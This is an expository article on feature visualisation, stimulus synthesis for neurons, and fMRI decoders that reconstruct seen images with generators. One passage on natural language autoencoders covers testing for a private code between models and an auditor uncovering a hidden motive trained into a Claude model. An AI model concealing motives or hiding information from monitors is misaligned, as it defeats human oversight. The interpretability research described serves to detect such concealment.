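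A case with two pixels shows why even a very simple function causes trouble. Take two units with these responses:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 at the all-black image and a maximum of 1 at the all-white one, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with only the left pixel white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Any single prediction used for both will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

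This failure depends on how we constrain the search. If we fix the norm of the image instead of limiting each pixel's brightness, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is proportional to the unit's weights. The picture for f is then much brighter on the left and the picture for g on the right, so we can tell them apart. No such remedy exists for an unrestricted function, which can take any lower value away from its peak.

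The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualisations are useless for the networks people train. In the experiments above, participants with synthetic images did better than those without any. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs from the dataset.

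This is reasonable, but the other evidence has to be of a different kind. Zimmermann and colleagues found that mixing photographs with synthetic images helped people no more than either alone, perhaps because both come from the same extreme of the unit's activation range. Photographs can mislead too, since someone with access to the network can manipulate which ones activate a unit most. Changing an image and measuring how the activation changes is a better test of a hypothesis, and it also works on living neurons.

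### Showing the image to the neuron

In 2019, three groups published experiments that returned synthetic images to the animals whose neurons had guided the synthesis. Edgar Walker and colleagues called their version, in the visual cortex of mice, an inception loop. It has four steps:

1. Record the responses of many neurons to a large set of images.
2. Train a network to predict those responses.
3. Follow the network's gradient to find the image with the highest predicted response for one neuron.
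4. Show this image to the same mouse and record the same neuron.

Hussain and Uludag (*BOLDREAMS*, 2025) note that the synthetic images activated the target neurons significantly more than the best images from the dataset did. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a similar approach in monkey area V4, and also tried to activate one recording site without activating others.

Carlos Ponce and colleagues also worked with monkeys but did not use an encoding model. They showed the animal a set of generated images, kept and recombined the codes of those that produced the strongest firing, and repeated the process with the new images. Wang and Ponce later used this search to find the peaks of their response maps.

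In experiments that use an encoding model, the search for a high predicted response can easily end at an image that exploits an error in the model, just as an unpenalised search produces noise that a classifier labels with great confidence. A strong response from the real neuron rules this out for the tested image. It also shows that the image is sufficient to drive the neuron, which tests inside the model cannot establish.

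A synthesised image that excites a neuron more than the best photograph is a more impressive result when the experimenter tried many photographs, because the neuron may respond even more strongly to a photograph outside the set.

The strong response also doesn't show that the image is the only one that produces it, or that everything in the image matters. In the three-pixel example, an experimenter who showed (1, 1, 0) to the first voxel would confirm the prediction, but (1, 1, 1) would confirm it equally well. The loop of colours that Wang and Ponce found is an example from a living neuron. They also calculated which region of the image was most closely related to the neuron's firing, which helps separate the object from what the generator placed around it.

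To test uniqueness directly, an experimenter who has found one successful image still has to look for others that differ from it as much as possible but produce the same response. To test whether a particular feature matters, they still have to remove it and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

### Images made for regions of the human brain

With fMRI, the target is usually the average response of a brain region, which contains many voxels and a vast number of neurons. Hussain and Uludag used the Natural Scenes Dataset and features from existing networks to build encoding models for the four participants who completed the whole experiment. They then started from noise and synthesised images to maximise a region's predicted response.

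The images contained a ring of features that, as expected, was larger for regions that respond farther from the centre of gaze. The features in the ring differed between models that predicted the voxels about equally well. The size of the ring therefore seems robust, but the shapes within it may come from the network used to build the model. Hussain and Uludag did not show the images to anyone in a scanner, so it is unknown whether one model's shapes would work better than another's.

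*NeuroVolve*, by Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), adds a diffusion model and some new scans. An existing vision-language model first converts an ordinary image, such as a photograph of a cat, into a set of numbers. An encoding model predicts the brain's response from these numbers, and gradient steps adjust them until the predicted response approaches a chosen target. The diffusion model then turns the adjusted numbers into a picture.

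The target can be a high response in one region, a low one, or a combination. Raising the predicted response of the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, gradually filled the images with faces. Doing the same for a region that responds to places filled them with buildings and landscapes. Raising the face area's predicted response while lowering the place area's gave faces on a plain background.

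Images made to lower a region's response were more varied than those made to raise it. Chen and colleagues suggest that many more kinds of image produce a low response than a high one. If so, an image made to suppress a region is an especially poor guide to what the region does, because it is an arbitrary one of the very many images that would suppress it.

For these visual regions, Chen and colleagues checked the images with a second encoding model, built on a different network and not used in the synthesis. Its predictions mostly matched the intended effect, which makes it less likely that the search had merely exploited a quirk of the first model. However, both models were trained on the same brain recordings and may share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a new scan would be.

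The new scans tested the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. Six people who had not contributed to the original dataset each viewed 325 images twice. There were 65 images in each of five sets:

- photographs with the highest predicted response
- photographs with the lowest predicted response
- photographs with a predicted response close to zero
- synthetic images made to raise the response, starting from the photographs near zero
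- synthetic images made to lower it, also starting from those photographs

As predicted, the synthetic images made to raise the response, mostly faces with strong expressions, produced significantly more activity in new people than the photographs they started from. Those made to lower it, mostly buildings and vehicles, produced less on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Neither synthetic set differed significantly from the corresponding set chosen from 72,000 photographs, so synthesis showed no significant advantage over choosing existing images.

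The statistics average over the six participants and treat the images as the sample, so they give a fair idea of how other images of the same kind would do, but less of an idea of how much people vary.

Responses to the synthetic images and the photographs did differ elsewhere in the brain. Chen and colleagues divided the brain into 378 regions. Of these, 78 responded differently to the synthetic images and photographs meant to raise the amygdala's response, and 84 responded differently to those meant to lower it. In both cases, some visual areas, including V4, responded more to the synthetic images, possibly because of their bright colours and textures, which were not part of the target and probably came from the generator. Two sets of images can thus have similar effects on the target region but clearly different effects on the brain as a whole.

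### From pictures of units to descriptions in words

Interest in pictures of single units has depended on whether single units are worth explaining. The unit that responded to both cats and cars had already led Olah and colleagues to suspect that combinations of units might be more meaningful. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers turned to combinations in 2023, and how the early hopes had faded by 2024–2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same network, and combinations that had seemed to represent one clear idea turned out to respond to many other things.

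Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models have one central job, in work that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*. A preliminary audit of one such model, Qwen3-32B, put the figure at about 90%, counting the two directions of a neuron's activity separately. Mowshowitz considers the result important but thinks some reactions to it went too far. Even if the estimate is right, a picture of the input that activates a unit most strongly may not fully describe the unit's main job.

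Other researchers have moved away from complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team now prefers methods that it can test on practical safety problems. Another recent approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic has used this method to check two versions of its language model, Claude, before release. People can read the text directly, whereas the output of Anthropic's earlier tools required careful interpretation by trained researchers.

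Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the method works. It takes the list of activations, h, in one layer of a language model as the model processes one token, which is a word or part of a word. A second model turns the list into a few paragraphs of text. A third model sees only the text and tries to reproduce the original list, giving an estimate ĥ. The researchers train the second and third models together to make ĥ as close to h as possible, and measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

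FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In this formula, h̄ is the average list of activations. A score of 0 means a system does no better than always returning the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is the same kind of consistency check as putting a reconstructed image back through an encoding model. It has the same weakness, because many texts may lead to nearly the same activations, and we can't tell from the score whether a given sentence in the text is true. The text also reflects a prior, since the researchers first trained the second model on summaries of documents, and its later descriptions keep the style of those summaries. Without this initial training, the model produced nonsense.

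Another risk is that the two models will develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

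Invented details are a more serious problem. The researchers compared the descriptions with the documents the language model had been reading and found many false claims. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

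Deleting a true claim from the text worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

These checks all test claims about what the model has read, which anyone can look up. Claims about what it is about to do need a different test, and researchers can test them by changing the model's activity. Claude completed a rhyme about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, cheese and a house, used the third model to calculate the corresponding change in activations, and added that change to Claude's activity. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the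 time. This is good evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the output, though some of the new endings were garbled.

Anthropic also reports a test on a version of Claude trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions, but had no access to the training data, identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The method writes hundreds of tokens for every token it describes, so the company does not consider it practical for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring during training.

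The best confirmation so far came from training data, outside the system itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, and often before anything in the question could have suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

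## Brain decoders built on image generators, 2019–2026

A decoder that picks from a library of photographs can return only pictures in that library, and averaging the best matches produces a blur. In the late 2010s, researchers began to synthesise new images instead. Most of their systems first use a regression or a trained network to translate the voxels into latent features, the numbers an existing network uses to represent an image. A generator then renders those features as a picture.

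Decoding through latent features helps make up for a shortage of brain data. Image networks learn from a million photographs or more, while a person in a scanner can view only a few thousand. Shen, Dwivedi and colleagues (2019) trained a network to map voxels directly to pixels in *End-to-End Deep Image Reconstruction From Human Brain Activity*, but they note that researchers often avoid this approach because they expect to have too little data.

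### Translating, then rendering

Let φ(x) be the latent features of image x. A simple way to translate a response r into features is ridge regression, which finds the table of weights W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − W rᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

over the training images xᵢ and their responses rᵢ. For a new response, the decoder calculates the features W r, and the generator turns them into a picture, often starting from random noise.

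When several training images evoke the same response, minimising the squared error favours the average of their features. In the three-pixel example, with the pixels as features, if the response (1, 1) came from the white dot three times out of four in the training data and from its negative once, the best estimate is (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). A generator that can only produce pure black and white pixels turns this into the nearest such image, (0, 1, 0). If the proportions had been reversed, the same response would have led to the negative, and the finished picture would have been equally sharp.

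| Step | What the response leaves open | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels to features | Which of several stimuli evoked the response | How often each kind of stimulus occurred in training |
| Features to picture | Which of many pictures with similar features to draw | The generator's training images and its random starting noise |
| Choice among several pictures, in some systems | Which picture to keep | Similarity to the decoded features |

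### Matching the features of a recognition network

Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, took their features from VGG19, the ImageNet classifier that Cadena and colleagues had searched for invariances. Three people each viewed 1,200 training photographs five times. For every one of the network's units, about 14.9 million in all, the researchers fitted a linear decoder that used at most 500 voxels. They then searched for an image whose features matched the decoded ones:

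x* = arg min ½ Σₗ βₗ ‖Φₗ(x) − yₗ‖²

Here yₗ is the list of decoded features for layer l, Φₗ(x) is the list that image x produces, and βₗ balances the layers. This is the feature inversion of Mahendran and Vedaldi, with features estimated from brain activity instead of recorded from a network.

When Shen and colleagues gave the search the true features of a photograph, it recovered the photograph almost completely, so the losses came mainly from translating voxel responses into features. The decoders calculated all 14.9 million features linearly from the same voxels, and a linear calculation cannot add independent information. Having more features than the 150,528 numbers in the image therefore did not guarantee that the features determined the image.

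The reconstructions often had light and dark reversed. In the network's first layer, the decoders predicted the size of many features better than their sign, which suggests that the voxels responded to contrast regardless of its direction. The same ambiguity, which Kay and colleagues had built into their encoding model, appeared here in the recordings.

In an optional version, the search adjusted the input of a trained generator instead of the pixels. The researchers tested whether each reconstruction resembled its original more than it resembled another test photograph. Judged by pixel correlation, it did in 76.1% of comparisons with the generator and 79.7% without. Human raters chose the original slightly more often with the generator (97.0%) than without (96.0%). The generator added eyes, faces and textures that made the reconstructions look more like photographs, but they matched the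 originals slightly less well pixel by pixel.

The most persuasive test used coloured shapes and letters, although all the training images were photographs. When the images were reconstructed without the generator, raters matched 91.0% of the shapes and 99.6% of the letters to the right original. A system that only recalled its training photographs could not have done this. The raters chose between just two shapes or two letters, and the researchers averaged the responses over 12 to 20 presentations, both of which made high scores easier to reach. The results still show that the response determined the outlines. Shapes were reconstructed better from early visual areas, and colours from the later area V4.

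### A coarse image and a description

In 2023, decoders began to use diffusion models that can generate detailed scenes from a text prompt. Many of these work on a compressed version of the image, z₀. Training adds noise to it in steps:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. A network learns to remove the noise, guided by a caption or other features.

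Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto, who had earlier reconstructed film clips with the Gallant laboratory, applied one such generator, Stable Diffusion, to brain scans. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes their method, which uses one ridge regression to predict the compressed image and another to predict features of its caption, with different voxels for each. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This A.I. Used Brain Scans to Recreate Images People Saw*, the first part recovered the perspective and layout, but only as cloudy, nonspecific figures, and the second supplied the objects. If the scan suggested an aeroplane, the system drew one in the position indicated by the first part. Other details could still be wrong, as when a locomotive the participant saw under a bright blue sky was reconstructed in grey fog.

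Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, developed a similar system called Brain-Diffuser. It works as follows:

1. A ridge regression predicts 91,168 latent features of an image model, which turns them into a coarse picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Two more regressions predict features from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. One regression predicts the image features and the other the caption features.
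3. The system enlarges and compresses the coarse picture, then adds 37 of a possible 50 steps of noise.
4. A diffusion model removes the noise again, guided by both sets of CLIP features. The image features have a weight of 0.6 and the caption features 0.4.

Even the first step uses the prior. The coarse image model has 75 layers of latent features, ordered from broad structure to fine detail. Ozcelik and VanRullen predict only the first 31 from brain activity and draw the rest at random from the model's prior, because predicting more layers made little difference.

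The noise in the third step controls how much of the coarse picture survives. If ᾱ is 0.04 where denoising starts, the coarse picture has a fifth of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.98. A single-point bright spot of height 1 shrinks to 0.2 and disappears in the noise. If the bright area covers 100 points, averaging over them reduces the noise to about 0.1 but leaves the signal at 0.2, so the area can still guide the result. The broad layout therefore comes from the coarse picture, while the diffusion model redraws the small details.

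For one photograph, the decoder produced an airliner on a runway, facing right under a blue sky, from all four participants' scans. For another, every version showed a person facing left and holding something, but the person's age, sex and clothing varied. Since the participants had viewed the same photograph, most of these variants must be wrong. The decoder also put a sea behind a scene that had none, drew human faces where a teddy bear hid a child's face, and turned a monkey into a child.

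### The shared dataset and its scores

Brain-Diffuser and most later systems use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Its photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, many with several objects. Participants viewed each photograph for three seconds, up to three times. Most photographs differed from person to person, but everyone saw a common set of about 1,000. Researchers reserve these for testing and usually average the responses to repeated viewings of the same photograph. Most papers report results for the four people who completed every session.

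The field has also settled on eight scores, which were still standard in 2026, for example in *MindAdapter* (2026).

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | Whether corresponding pixels are bright and dark together; 1 is perfect |
| Structural similarity | Agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern within small areas, usually in greyscale; 1 is perfect |
| Two-way identification in AlexNet, layers 2 and 5 | Agreement in the earlier features of a classifier, such as edges and textures; chance is 50% |
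| Two-way identification in Inception and CLIP | Agreement in late features, which reflect objects and the kind of scene; chance is 50% |
| Distance in EfficientNet and SwAV | One minus the correlation between late features, averaged over images; 0 is perfect |

In two-way identification, a reconstruction passes if its features resemble those of the true image more than those of another test image. A decoder can therefore score high without identifying the exact image. The test set of 1,000 images contains 14 photographs of zebras. Suppose a decoder returns the same zebra for all 14, and this zebra resembles each of them more than it resembles any photograph of something else. The decoder would pass about 99.3% of its comparisons for those photographs. If it had to pick the exact photograph out of all 1,000, it would be right for only one of the 14.

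Structural similarity has a different weakness, in that a decoder may score well on it even if its output barely depends on the neural response. In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) trained some decoders from scratch on only 10 or 30 minutes of data. Some of these decoders may have produced much the same nonsense whatever the response was, yet their reconstructions scored well on structural similarity.

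### From MindEye to MindEye2

MindEye (Scotti et al., 2023) replaces the linear translation with a network of 940 million parameters. During training, one part of the network learns to decode each scan into features that are close to the CLIP features of the photograph the person saw and far from those of other photographs. The resulting vectors point in the right direction but differ in other ways from the features of any real image. A small diffusion model, called a diffusion prior, converts them into typical CLIP features, so a generative prior affects the reconstruction even before the image generator runs.

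MindEye also has a separate branch that decodes a coarse image. For each brain response, it generates 16 images and keeps the one whose CLIP features best match the decoded features. This guards against unlucky starting noise, but any error in the decoded features affects both the images and the choice among them.

A retrieval test, which needs no generator, provides better evidence about the decoded features. For one participant, MindEye identified the exact photograph 93.2% of the time among 982 candidates, which included more than a dozen photographs of zebras. Category information alone could not produce that accuracy, so the features must contain information about the particular photograph.

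MindEye2 reduces the amount of scanning needed from each new person. A separate ridge regression for each person maps their voxels to a shared 4,096-dimensional space, and the rest of the network is the same for everyone. Scotti and colleagues trained it on seven people, then adapted it to an eighth using one hour of scans, or 750 image presentations. When given a photograph's true CLIP features, MindEye2's generator produced a nearly identical image, so here too most of the errors arose before the generation step.

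The pictures that Scotti and colleagues first generated from decoded features often looked distorted, so a second diffusion model refined them, guided by a caption also predicted from the scan. People preferred the refined pictures 72% of the time. But the unrefined pictures scored higher on some measures, including one based on Inception features (96.4% against 95.4%). An encoding model also predicted the measured brain activity slightly better from the unrefined pictures. The researchers suggest that refinement may trade some agreement with the brain for a more natural appearance.

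### Brain-IT

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, aims to reproduce position and colour more accurately. Michal Irani, who leads the team at the Weizmann Institute, told The Jewish Chronicle that existing models preserve an image's meaning reasonably well but tend to get its composition and colour wrong (*AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*). The paper attributes this partly to diffusion models, which can produce a realistic picture with little guidance from the brain.

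Brain-IT starts with an encoding model that learns a list of numbers for each voxel. Beliy told Live Science, for *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, that the list captures what the voxel responds to in images, such as faces, or edges in a certain place. The researchers use these lists to sort about 40,000 voxels per person into 128 groups, which all participants share. A network summarises the activity of each group, combines information across groups, and predicts features for separate parts of the picture. The exact number of groups matters little, as pixel correlation fell only from 0.386 to 0.379 when eight were used.

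The decoder has two branches. The structural branch predicts features of a VGG classifier, then adjusts an initially untrained image network until its output has those features. The network's design favours coherent images even without training photographs. This produces a coarse picture with the main colours and outlines. The semantic branch predicts 256 sets of CLIP features, which guide a diffusion model. As in Brain-Diffuser, the system adds noise to the coarse picture, and the diffusion model finishes it.

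Beliy and colleagues also trained the decoder on about 120,000 COCO photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner, using scans predicted by the encoding model. The idea comes from an earlier paper by the same laboratory, *From voxels to pixels and back* (Beliy, Gaziv and colleagues), which also trained on images without scans. Adding the photographs raised pixel correlation from 0.365 to 0.386 and two-way identification in CLIP features from 95.2% to 96.4%. The photographs add no new brain measurements, so the decoder can only learn from them what photographs look like and how the encoding model responds to them.

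For a new person, the system learns only the lists that describe that person's voxels and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The other participants' data therefore serve as a second prior, about how brains respond to pictures.

| System and data from the person tested | Pixel correlation | Structural similarity | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto, 40 hours | 0.246 | 0.410 | 83.8% | 82.1% |
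| Brain-Diffuser, 40 hours | 0.273 | 0.365 | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| MindEye, 40 hours | 0.319 | 0.360 | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| MindEye2, 40 hours | 0.322 | 0.431 | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT, 40 hours | 0.386 | 0.486 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| MindEye2, 1 hour | 0.195 | 0.419 | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| Brain-IT, 1 hour | 0.331 | 0.473 | 94.4% | 93.0% |

Scotti and colleagues recalculated the older systems' scores on all 40 sessions, so the comparison is reasonably fair. With one hour of data, Brain-IT performs about as well as MindEye2 does with 40 hours. For one participant, even 15 minutes of data gave a pixel correlation of 0.336 and a score of 91.3% on CLIP features.

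The newer *Neurons++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not clearly improve on Brain-IT. It reports the best pixel correlation in its comparison, 0.355, but that comparison uses Brain-IT's results from only one hour of data. Brain-IT's full result is 0.386.

Brain-IT still makes mistakes that nobody could spot without seeing the original image. The Brighter Side of News article *New AI can reconstruct what you’re looking at by reading brain activity* describes a dog in a bathtub reconstructed as a goat of similar colour, and a cake reconstructed as three sandwiches. Beliy and colleagues explain that for some scans the system gets the content roughly right but the layout wrong, or the reverse.

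### Why the finished picture can score lower

In four of these systems, the coarse picture has a higher pixel correlation than the finished one. The Brain-Diffuser figures come from one participant, and the others are averages over four participants.

| System | Pixel correlation, coarse | Pixel correlation, finished | CLIP, coarse | CLIP, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.358 | 0.305 | 71.1% | 92.5% |
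| MindEye | 0.360 | 0.309 | 59.2% | 94.1% |
| MindEye2 | 0.399 | 0.322 | 57.2% | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 0.438 | 0.386 | 85.8% | 96.4% |

As with the film clips, a blurred average of the candidates matches the stimulus better than a sharp picture drawn from the posterior. If the response predicts a share ρ of the variation in the pixels, the average has a correlation of √ρ with the stimulus, and the sharp picture has a correlation of ρ. When ρ is 0.16, the correlations are 0.4 and 0.16. Real systems lose much less correlation than this because their finished pictures keep part of the coarse picture.

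The CLIP score rises partly because the finished picture is sharper, and partly because it contains semantic features. These come from the scan, as the coarse picture does, and they let the finished picture show the right kind of object where the coarse one shows only a patch of colour. The generator also adds legs, fur and background, which make the object recognisable, but many of their pixels are in the wrong place.

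### The case that decoders extract more signal

The developers base their argument on photographs that were not used to train the decoder. If a scan contained no information about which test photograph was on the screen, the reconstruction would be equally likely to resemble the true photograph or another one, and two-way identification would average 50%, however realistic the generator's images were. A generator can produce a plausible beach without a scan, but only the scan can indicate whether the person was looking at one. Scores far above chance must therefore reflect information in the scan.

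A better image generator also probably doesn't explain Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2, because both start from the same diffusion model. Brain-IT's developers trained that model further and added photographs with predicted scans, but without those photographs, Brain-IT still reached a pixel correlation of 0.365 and a CLIP score of 95.2%, both higher than MindEye2's. Its coarse branch, which uses no diffusion model, has the highest pixel correlation in the table.

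The difference between Brain-IT and MindEye2 is clearer on harder tests. For one participant, Beliy and colleagues used CLIP features to match each reconstruction to its original among 1,000 photographs. They succeeded 39.3% of the time with Brain-IT and 23.8% with MindEye2. They also calculated structural similarity in colour, which was 0.472 for Brain-IT and 0.383 for MindEye2. These results are strong evidence that Brain-IT recovers more about layout and colour from the same recordings.

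The argument applies to the average picture but not to every detail. As in the film reconstructions, the prior may supply some of the correct colours, since a decoder that identifies a surfer can fill in blue water. Later researchers have tried to separate the prior's contribution from the brain's by limiting how much information passes from the brain to the generator.

This kind of guess is more reliable on NSD because the dataset's training and test photographs both come from COCO, as do Brain-IT's 120,000 extra photographs. The combinations of objects, layouts and colours that a decoder learns in training are therefore likely to recur in the test. Some decoders that scored well on NSD have done much worse on other datasets.

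## Choosing among candidate images with an encoding model

A decoder built on a diffusion model produces a different image each time it starts from different noise. MindEye chooses among 16 such images by comparing their features with those decoded from the scan. An encoding model allows a more direct comparison because it predicts the response to each image, so the decoder can keep the image whose predicted response is closest to the measured one. Decoders from 2008–2011 searched libraries of photographs this way, and from 2020 researchers revived the method with generated candidates. The method uses only the scan to choose an image and doesn't compare the candidates with the true photograph.

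### A generator in place of the library

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *BigGAN-based Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, returned to the scans from Kay's experiment. Their generator, BigGAN, had learned from ImageNet to turn a category and 120 random numbers into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The decoder has five steps:

1. A classifier estimates from the scan which of ten broad categories the photograph belonged to, such as mammals, buildings or plants.
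2. BigGAN generates about 100,000 pictures from the matching ImageNet categories.
3. The program converts the pictures to greyscale and adds a circular mask, so that they look like the photographs in the experiment.
4. An encoding model predicts the response of V1, V2 and V3 to each picture.
5. The pictures with the smallest squared difference between predicted and measured responses become the reconstructions.

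The classifier determines the subject of the picture, and the encoding model determines its layout. Qiao and colleagues also ran the search with random categories, which shows what the early visual areas contribute on their own. The ten best pictures for each scan had similar broad arrangements of light and dark, but sometimes showed different subjects. For example, the third-best candidate for a photograph of open ground in front of shady trees was a picture of a zebra.

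For one participant, the classifier chose the correct category about 46% of the time. When it chooses the wrong one, the generator produces no images from the correct category, so the encoding model cannot correct the mistake. The reconstruction may still have the right layout. Using decoded rather than random categories raised the average structural similarity only from 0.322 to 0.343, probably because this score depends mainly on layout.

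Qiao and colleagues describe the generator, BigGAN, as an infinite image library, and report that it gave better reconstructions than a search through ImageNet. But each search of the generator's output examines only 100,000 pictures, a tiny part of what a generator with 120 free numbers can produce. Picking one of those pictures takes about 17 bits of information, compared with 7 for one of Kay's 120 photographs. BigGAN's pictures also tend to be less varied than real photographs, so the best match may be one it would rarely or never generate.

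### Searching in rounds

A search can explore more possible images if each round of candidates builds on the best from the previous round. Kneeland, Ojeda and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing seen images from human brain activity via guided stochastic search*, contrasted this approach with the brute-force searches of earlier algorithms. They developed it further in *Second Sight* with Thomas Naselaris, who had introduced the photograph library as a prior in 2009.

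The search begins with a library of 63,000 COCO photographs that the participant never viewed. An encoding model scores each one against the scan. The program averages the CLIP features of the best 100 and the structural features of the best 25, and Stable Diffusion generates new pictures from these averages. The best four new pictures guide the next round. Over six rounds, the share of noise added to the guiding pictures falls from 0.92 to 0.62, so the candidates become more alike.

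The library still influences the result through its averages. *Second Sight* gives the example of trains, which often appear near buildings in COCO. If the scan suggests a building, the best matches will probably include some trains, which will shift the starting features towards trains. The generator may also add information that doesn't come from the scan. Stable Diffusion's training data contained 65 of the photographs that NSD reserves for testing, so the researchers left these out.

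The paper's central argument is that a whole family of images always fits a given pattern of brain activity equally well. If so, a search should be able to find images that fit the scan better than the photograph the person saw. In higher visual areas, the best candidates matched or exceeded the true photograph's average score in the first round. In V1 they were still below it after the last round, and V2, V3 and V4 fell in between. The researchers propose using the speed of this convergence to measure how invariant each area is.

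Noise alone could produce some of this effect. In the three-pixel example, suppose the stimulus is (0, 1, 0) and its true response is (1, 1), but noise changes the measurement to (1.1, 0.95). The images (0.15, 0.95, 0) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.75) both fit the measurement exactly, so both score higher than the stimulus. The first is close to the stimulus, while the second is nearly its negative. An image that outscores the true one is therefore evidence that the score cannot identify the true image, but not that the brain treats the two images as the same.

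*Second Sight* also changes the scan before scoring. The researchers trained a network to convert each scan into the response that the encoding model predicts for the photograph shown. This removes noise, but also any real activity that the encoding model cannot predict. The conversion explains why the correlations between predicted and "measured" activity are so high, about 0.9, and makes them hard to compare with those of other systems.

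### Brain-optimised inference

Kneeland, Ojeda and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized inference improves reconstructions of fMRI brain activity*, attached a similar search to an existing decoder. It starts from a good reconstruction instead of a library, and compares candidates with the measured activity itself, averaged over repeated viewings. The procedure is as follows:

1. MindEye decodes the scan into a set of CLIP features, which describe the content, and a coarse picture, which describes the layout.
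2. A diffusion model generates a small library of pictures from both.
3. An encoding model trained on brain data predicts the response to each picture.
4. The program calculates the correlation, across voxels, between each predicted response and the measured one.
5. The four pictures with the highest correlations replace the coarse picture as guides to layout, and each produces a new batch. The CLIP features stay the same.
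6. The program adds less noise in each round, so the batches become narrower.
7. The search stops when the predicted responses to a batch vary no more than the person's responses to repeated viewings of the same photograph, or after ten rounds.
8. The batch with the highest average correlation becomes the output, and its highest-scoring picture is the final reconstruction.

Fifty-four people saw test photographs, each with its own reconstruction and that of another photograph, and picked the correct reconstruction 95.62% of the time. In 56.87% of 3,928 direct comparisons, they judged the new reconstruction closer to the photograph than MindEye's. This advantage is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

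| Measure | MindEye | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.310 | 0.259 |
| Structural similarity | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Two-way identification, AlexNet layer 2 | 94.69% | 93.92% |
| Two-way identification, Inception | 93.81% | 93.88% |
| Two-way identification, CLIP | 93.84% | 93.85% |
| Correlation of predicted and measured activity, V1 | 0.333 | 0.386 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured activity, visual cortex | 0.356 | 0.416 |

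Pixel correlation probably dropped for the same reason that it drops from coarse to finished pictures in other decoders, since sharp generated pictures replace MindEye's blurred one as guides after the first round. The measures of content barely changed. The correlation with brain activity rose clearly, but the search selected pictures for this correlation, using the same encoding model that calculated the final score. The human judgements are therefore the best evidence that the search improved the pictures.

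Kneeland and colleagues again found an order among visual areas when they applied the stopping rule to each area separately. Higher areas reached the required spread first and V1 last. They relate this to the greater invariance of higher areas, but the design of the search may also contribute. All the candidates for a scan share CLIP features, so they probably show similar objects and differ mainly in layout. Predicted responses in object-sensitive areas would then vary little even in the first round. The correlation with measured activity, by contrast, rose more steeply in V1 to V4 than in higher areas, as one would expect if the search mostly adjusts layout.

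### Candidate sentences and random seeds

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to speech, with a language model in place of the image generator. The decoder keeps a list of possible word sequences, and the language model proposes ways to continue each one. An encoding model predicts the brain's response to every continuation, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted responses best fit the scan. It then repeats this for the next words.

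Keeping several sequences matters because people say two or three words a second and the blood signal is slow, so a single scan reflects many words. A sequence that looks second-best now may fit later scans better.

If the encoding model's features mostly represent meaning, it will predict nearly the same response to two sentences with nearly the same meaning. The decoder may recover the gist, but the language model determines whether the output says "doctor" or "physician". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) noted that the study had only three participants, who each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and that the decoded output was still not always accurate.

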